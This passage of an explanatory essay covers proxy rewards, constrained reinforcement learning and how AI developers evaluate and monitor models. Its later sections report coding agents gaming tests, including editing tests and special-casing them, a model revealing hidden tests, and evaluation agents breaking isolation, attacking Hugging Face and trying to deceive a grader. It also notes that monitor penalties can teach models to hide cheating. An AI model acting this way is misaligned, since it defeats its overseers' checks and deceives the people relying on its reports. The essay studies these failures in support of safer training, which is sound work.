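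Marklund and colleagues leave open whether systems with frozen weights are safe, and call for research into when they are. Their theorem concerns an agent that learns how its environment works and then maximises a proxy. They interpret early stopping and penalties for moving away from a base policy as limits on how much the agent learns about that environment. Freezing the weights limits this learning less than it appears to, because an agent that can read files and run commands may still learn a great deal about its surroundings within a single task.

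Such an agent may also have a proxy to pursue, namely the user's instructions. The instructions leave out part of what the user wants, and the easiest plan that satisfies them literally is one the user would have rejected. Belenky and colleagues describe this as the counterpart of reward hacking for deployed systems.

### Putting a limit on harm

A designer who fears a particular kind of harm can specify it separately from the reward. Constrained reinforcement learning uses a reward function R and a cost function C, and looks for the policy that solves

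maximise Σ η(s, a) R(s, a), subject to Σ η(s, a) C(s, a) ≤ d

where d is the highest expected cost she will accept. The cost is linear in η, just as the return is, so the limit makes a flat cut through the polytope of policies. In a small environment, linear programming finds the best policy in what remains.

In the running example, let a flattering answer have a cost of 1 and any other answer a cost of 0, with d = 0.1. To set these costs, the designer needs to know that flattery is bad, but doesn't need to know how bad. Under this constraint, the policy with the highest rating flatters 10 per cent of the time and otherwise answers accurately. Its true return is 2.8 in case one and 4.4 in case two, compared with 1.93 and 1.80 at the stopping point.

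A fixed penalty for flattery would not give the same control. If the penalty is below 1, the assistant always flatters, and if it is above 1, the assistant never does. At exactly 1, flattery and accuracy earn the same penalised reward, so every mixture of the two scores equally. The limit sets the mixture without the designer having to choose a penalty.

But the cost function is also a proxy. Suppose a classifier computes the cost and catches 95 per cent of the starting model's flattering answers, missing only the subtle ones, which users rate just as highly. The policy with the highest rating then gives only subtle flattery. The classifier catches none of it, despite its accuracy on the starting model's answers, so the measured cost is zero and the policy stays within the limit. Its true return is 1 in case one and −1 in case two, the same as if there were no limit.

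For any limit on C that some policy can meet, the policy that maximises R within that limit also maximises R − λC for some λ ≥ 0. R − λC is a single reward function, so the results about misspecified rewards apply to it.

Even with a perfect cost function, the limit applies only to the average cost per use. If a disaster has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.001, the limit allows a thousand disasters in a million uses.

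A constraint is still easier to get right than a reward when, for example, the designer can name something that must not run out but can't say what it is worth. In the earlier example with two attributes, a robot that raised a at the expense of b could reduce utility to about −22,000 if b could fall to −10. If b must stay above −1, utility stays above about −3.1, compared with a best possible value of −2. The designer needs only a rough idea of a safe level for b, but she does have to recognise that b matters.

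Constraints also work well when a violation is visible in the action itself. Checking whether an agent has written to a protected file doesn't require the judgement needed to assess whether its program is good. Such a rule can be too broad without doing much harm, because the agent only loses some useful options. An operating system can also enforce the rule in every run, whatever training did to the model.

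### What each kind of knowledge permits

The methods covered so far need different things from the deployer, and she may not have any of them.

| What the deployer can establish | Method | Guarantee | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward | Stop training when the next step fails Karwowski and colleagues' test | No possible true reward falls before training stops | Average losses of 10 to 44 per cent in small environments; impractical for language models |
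| The correlation between the two rewards under a trusted policy | Penalise changes in occupancy, or maximise the worst case for that correlation | True return no lower than the trusted policy's, if training finds the optimum | Little room for good behaviour that the trusted policy rarely shows |
| Occasional true evaluations | Keep the saved version with the best true score, and correct the reward where it is wrong | An estimate of the true return in situations like those sampled | Expert time; rare failures may go unnoticed |
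| Only that a trusted policy rarely does harm | Best-of-n with a small n, or a quantilizer | Expected harm at most n times (or 1/q times) the trusted policy's | Modest gains, with no guarantee of any |
| None of these | Keep current practice, or experiment where mistakes are reversible | None | The benefits of the new system |

When a deployer doesn't know how a frozen policy was trained, only evaluations using the true reward can establish anything about it. Like the bound for best-of-n and quantilizers, these evaluations need no assumption about how the proxy relates to the true reward.

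True evaluations require many trials when failures are rare. If 3,000 independent trials produce no failure, the deployer can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. She needs about 3 million trials without a failure to show that it is below 1 in a million.

Evaluations also become less reliable when they are used to choose between versions. Suppose ten saved versions of a model are equally good, and the evaluation of each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The version with the highest score will look about 1.5 points better than it is. Testing that version again on a fresh sample corrects this, but a developer who changes the model after every evaluation is gradually optimising for the evaluation too.

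### Coding agents and impossible tests

A true evaluation has to measure something that the agent can't fake. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often coding agents fake success on tasks scored by tests. It takes short programming problems from LiveCodeBench and bugs in real software projects from SWE-bench, and alters the tests to contradict the written specification. In one version, a single test expects a wrong answer, and in the other, two tests contradict each other. The instructions tell the agent to follow the specification, so any program that passes the tests violates those instructions, and the pass rate measures how often the agent cheats.

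A language model wrote the altered tests. For the software projects, the researchers discarded any altered test that the original repair or an empty one could pass, which removed 8.8 per cent of the single changes and 3.4 per cent of the contradictions.

When a single test was wrong, GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of the software projects but 2.9 per cent of the short problems. The next table gives the rates the paper states for contradictory tests.

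| Contradictory tests | GPT-5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software projects, strict instructions | 54% | 49% | 50% |
| Software projects, looser instructions | 66% | | 55% |
| Software projects, with an option to stop and ask for help | 9% | 12% | |
| Short problems, strict instructions | 1% | 33% | |
| Short problems, looser instructions | over 85% | over 85% | |

Under the strict instructions, the agent was to stop and explain if a test was wrong, and not to tailor its code to the tests. These instructions nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on the short problems without any change to its weights. A policy that maximised the number of passed tests would have cheated under both sets of instructions. This supports Turner's point that a trained model need not be pursuing its training reward, and it makes instructions an easy first defence. They reduced cheating far less in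 the software projects, which more closely resemble real work.

The option to stop worked much better there for the two OpenAI models, but much less well for Claude Opus 4.1. Without it, an honest agent facing an impossible task can only fail. Developers could apply the same idea in training by rewarding correct reports that a task is impossible, but they would need to check the reports to avoid rewarding agents for giving up on tasks that are possible.

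Zhong and colleagues also tested a constraint by making the tests read-only. This stopped agents from cheating by editing the tests, which particularly helped with Claude Opus 4.1 because that was its main method. Agents could still write code that recognised the tests and treated them as special cases. The rule "don't edit the tests" was easy to specify and enforce, but it was a proxy for "don't cheat". Hiding the tests entirely brought successful cheating close to zero, but it also worsened performance on the ordinary versions of the tasks.

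As expected, allowing several submissions instead of one raised the average pass rate across all models on ordinary software tasks from 80 to 83 per cent, and the average cheating rate on contradictory tasks from 33 to 38 per cent.

These rates don't estimate how often agents cheat in ordinary work, because an honest agent can't pass these tasks. They may also understate weak models' tendency to cheat, since a weak model can try to cheat and fail. The models date from 2025. More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one.

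### When the evaluation itself becomes a target

METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, met the same problem in June when it tried to measure the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR usually measures a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In some cases the model used its submissions to reveal hidden tests.

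METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which gives an estimated time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting cheating as success raises the estimate to more than 270 hours. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gives 71 hours, but the interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours because little data remains for the longest tasks. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement.

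The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and the difference comes entirely from how the evaluator scores the same behaviour. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for someone who wants to know how much honest work the model will deliver. It can understate what the model is able to do, since a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it. A deployer who wants to know both needs two measurements. (OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication. METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result.)

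In July 2026, agents in another evaluation went far beyond their tasks. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to exploit a given weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string, the "flag", as proof. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, discovered a way to communicate. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The investigators concluded that these agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

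Many of the agents that first looked for a way to cheat had tasks that were impossible by accident. So the conditions that Zhong and colleagues created deliberately also arise unintentionally.

The agents worked out within hours how to produce the flags. They kept going because they believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained in the wrong way. They put much of their effort into ways of deceiving this check, which METR understands OpenAI had not implemented. The proxy that shaped the agents' behaviour was therefore their own guess about the scorer, and a deployer who knew only the real scoring rule would not have predicted what they did.

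The runs were evaluations, not training, so the optimisation happened at the time of use. This is evidence that models can pursue a score competently without further training, which bears on the question Marklund and colleagues leave open. It doesn't show that models in ordinary use pursue a fixed objective across tasks. The investigation was also short, with six days on OpenAI's premises, and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse more than a thousand long transcripts.

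### What developers do in response

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for frontier reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines recommend cleaning up training tasks, adjusting graders to penalise attempts to exploit the environment, and keeping unalterable records of agents' actions. They also recommend not showing automated graders a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts.

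Developers use the chain of thought to detect cheating. If a grader received it, training would reward reasoning that the grader scored highly, and a model could score better by leaving its intention to cheat out of the text. Hiding the reasoning from the grader removes this direct pressure and preserves a second source of evidence about the model.

Penalising the exploits a monitor catches carries a similar risk. In the ImpossibleBench experiments, language-model monitors detected 86 to 89 per cent of cheating on the short problems but only 42 to 65 per cent in the software projects. If a developer penalises every cheat such a monitor catches, training still rewards the cheats it misses. Alarms can then fall to zero while cheating becomes more common, just as the flattery classifier ended up catching nothing. It is safer to repair the task so that the exploit no longer works, or to keep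 one monitor that never influences training.

METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's visible misbehaviour partly reassuring because OpenAI had detected and reported it. If later models showed much less misbehaviour, METR could become more worried, since the models might have learned to avoid detection.

Developers also rely on held-out evaluations, which they keep separate from the training reward. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed in important ways during internal use, and no existing evaluation had captured these failures. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the incidents. It reports that doing better on these led to safer behaviour in real use, and concludes that evaluations should match the kinds and lengths of task a model will meet after deployment. The formula for the true return implies the same advice,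 because a sample is informative about a frozen policy only if it comes from the occupancy measure that the policy will have in use.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* calls its evaluations proxies. One difficulty is that models can recognise a test. In one study, models that reasoned a lot about what a test was meant to detect respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests made them look worse than they were, the opposite of what OpenAI had expected. OpenAI therefore also observes models in real use, replays real conversations with new models, and uses other AI agents to search for situations in which a model misbehaves.

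Several of these practices contribute to safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. The September guidelines extend the idea to training runs, but describe safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledge that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment.

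OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, after a research model gained limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, with internet access blocked. Two days earlier, OpenAI had called safety cases an aspiration, so a complete safety case was probably not a condition for resuming. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced, and required a safety review before a model moves to the next stage of development or deployment.

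As another precaution, OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August while it trained and evaluated models at a smaller scale. This is sensible if behaviour changes gradually with scale, but it may change abruptly. In Pan and colleagues' traffic experiment, larger networks suddenly learned to stop the car on the ramp.

In November, OpenAI also gave four outside organisations access to some of its internal resources. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes this but argues it falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. One of the four, Apollo Research, will test the claim that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. This is a narrower question than how far the proxy is from the true reward. Assessors can start by checking whether episodes in which a model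 attempted subversion earned more reward than similar episodes without it, but they can't do this for kinds of subversion that nobody has detected.

### Does anyone estimate what the theorems need?

No developer appears to have published an estimate of the angle between its training reward and a better measure of what it wants. Nor does any appear to have published an estimate of the correlation between the two under a reference policy, together with a measure of how far training moved the model. OpenAI comes closest, having found that models with better evaluation scores tended to behave better in real use. But it gives no figure, and it compares different models, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues' bound requires the correlation between the true reward and the training reward across the behaviour of one reference policy.

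Developers could estimate that correlation with little data. If experts scored 400 of the original model's answers and the correlation came out at 0.7, the margin of error would be about 0.05, assuming roughly normal scores. But the resulting guarantee would be too weak to be useful for long answers. For the 1,000-token answer in the earlier example, where the chi-squared divergence is about 21,000, the proxy return would have to rise by more than 100 standard deviations before the bound guaranteed any improvement. Developers therefore have little reason to measure the correlation for this purpose until someone proves a tighter bound.

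OpenAI tracks signs of misalignment during reinforcement learning and uses them to decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. This serves as a stopping rule, but without a guarantee, because it covers only failures that the monitors detect.

When a program computes the reward, developers could estimate the true return more directly by having experts review a random sample of the passing solutions at intervals during training. If a failed solution is worth nothing, the rate of real success is the pass rate times the share of passing solutions that the experts accept. Suppose the pass rate rises from 50 to 60 per cent while the share accepted falls from 95 to 75 per cent. Real success has then dropped from 47.5 to 45 per cent, and the developer should go back to the earlier version.

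Deliberately impossible tasks would make cheating easier to detect, since a model can pass them only by cheating and no expert has to review the result. Developers would have to exclude these tasks from the training reward, so that the model isn't rewarded for cheating, and make them hard to distinguish from real tasks.
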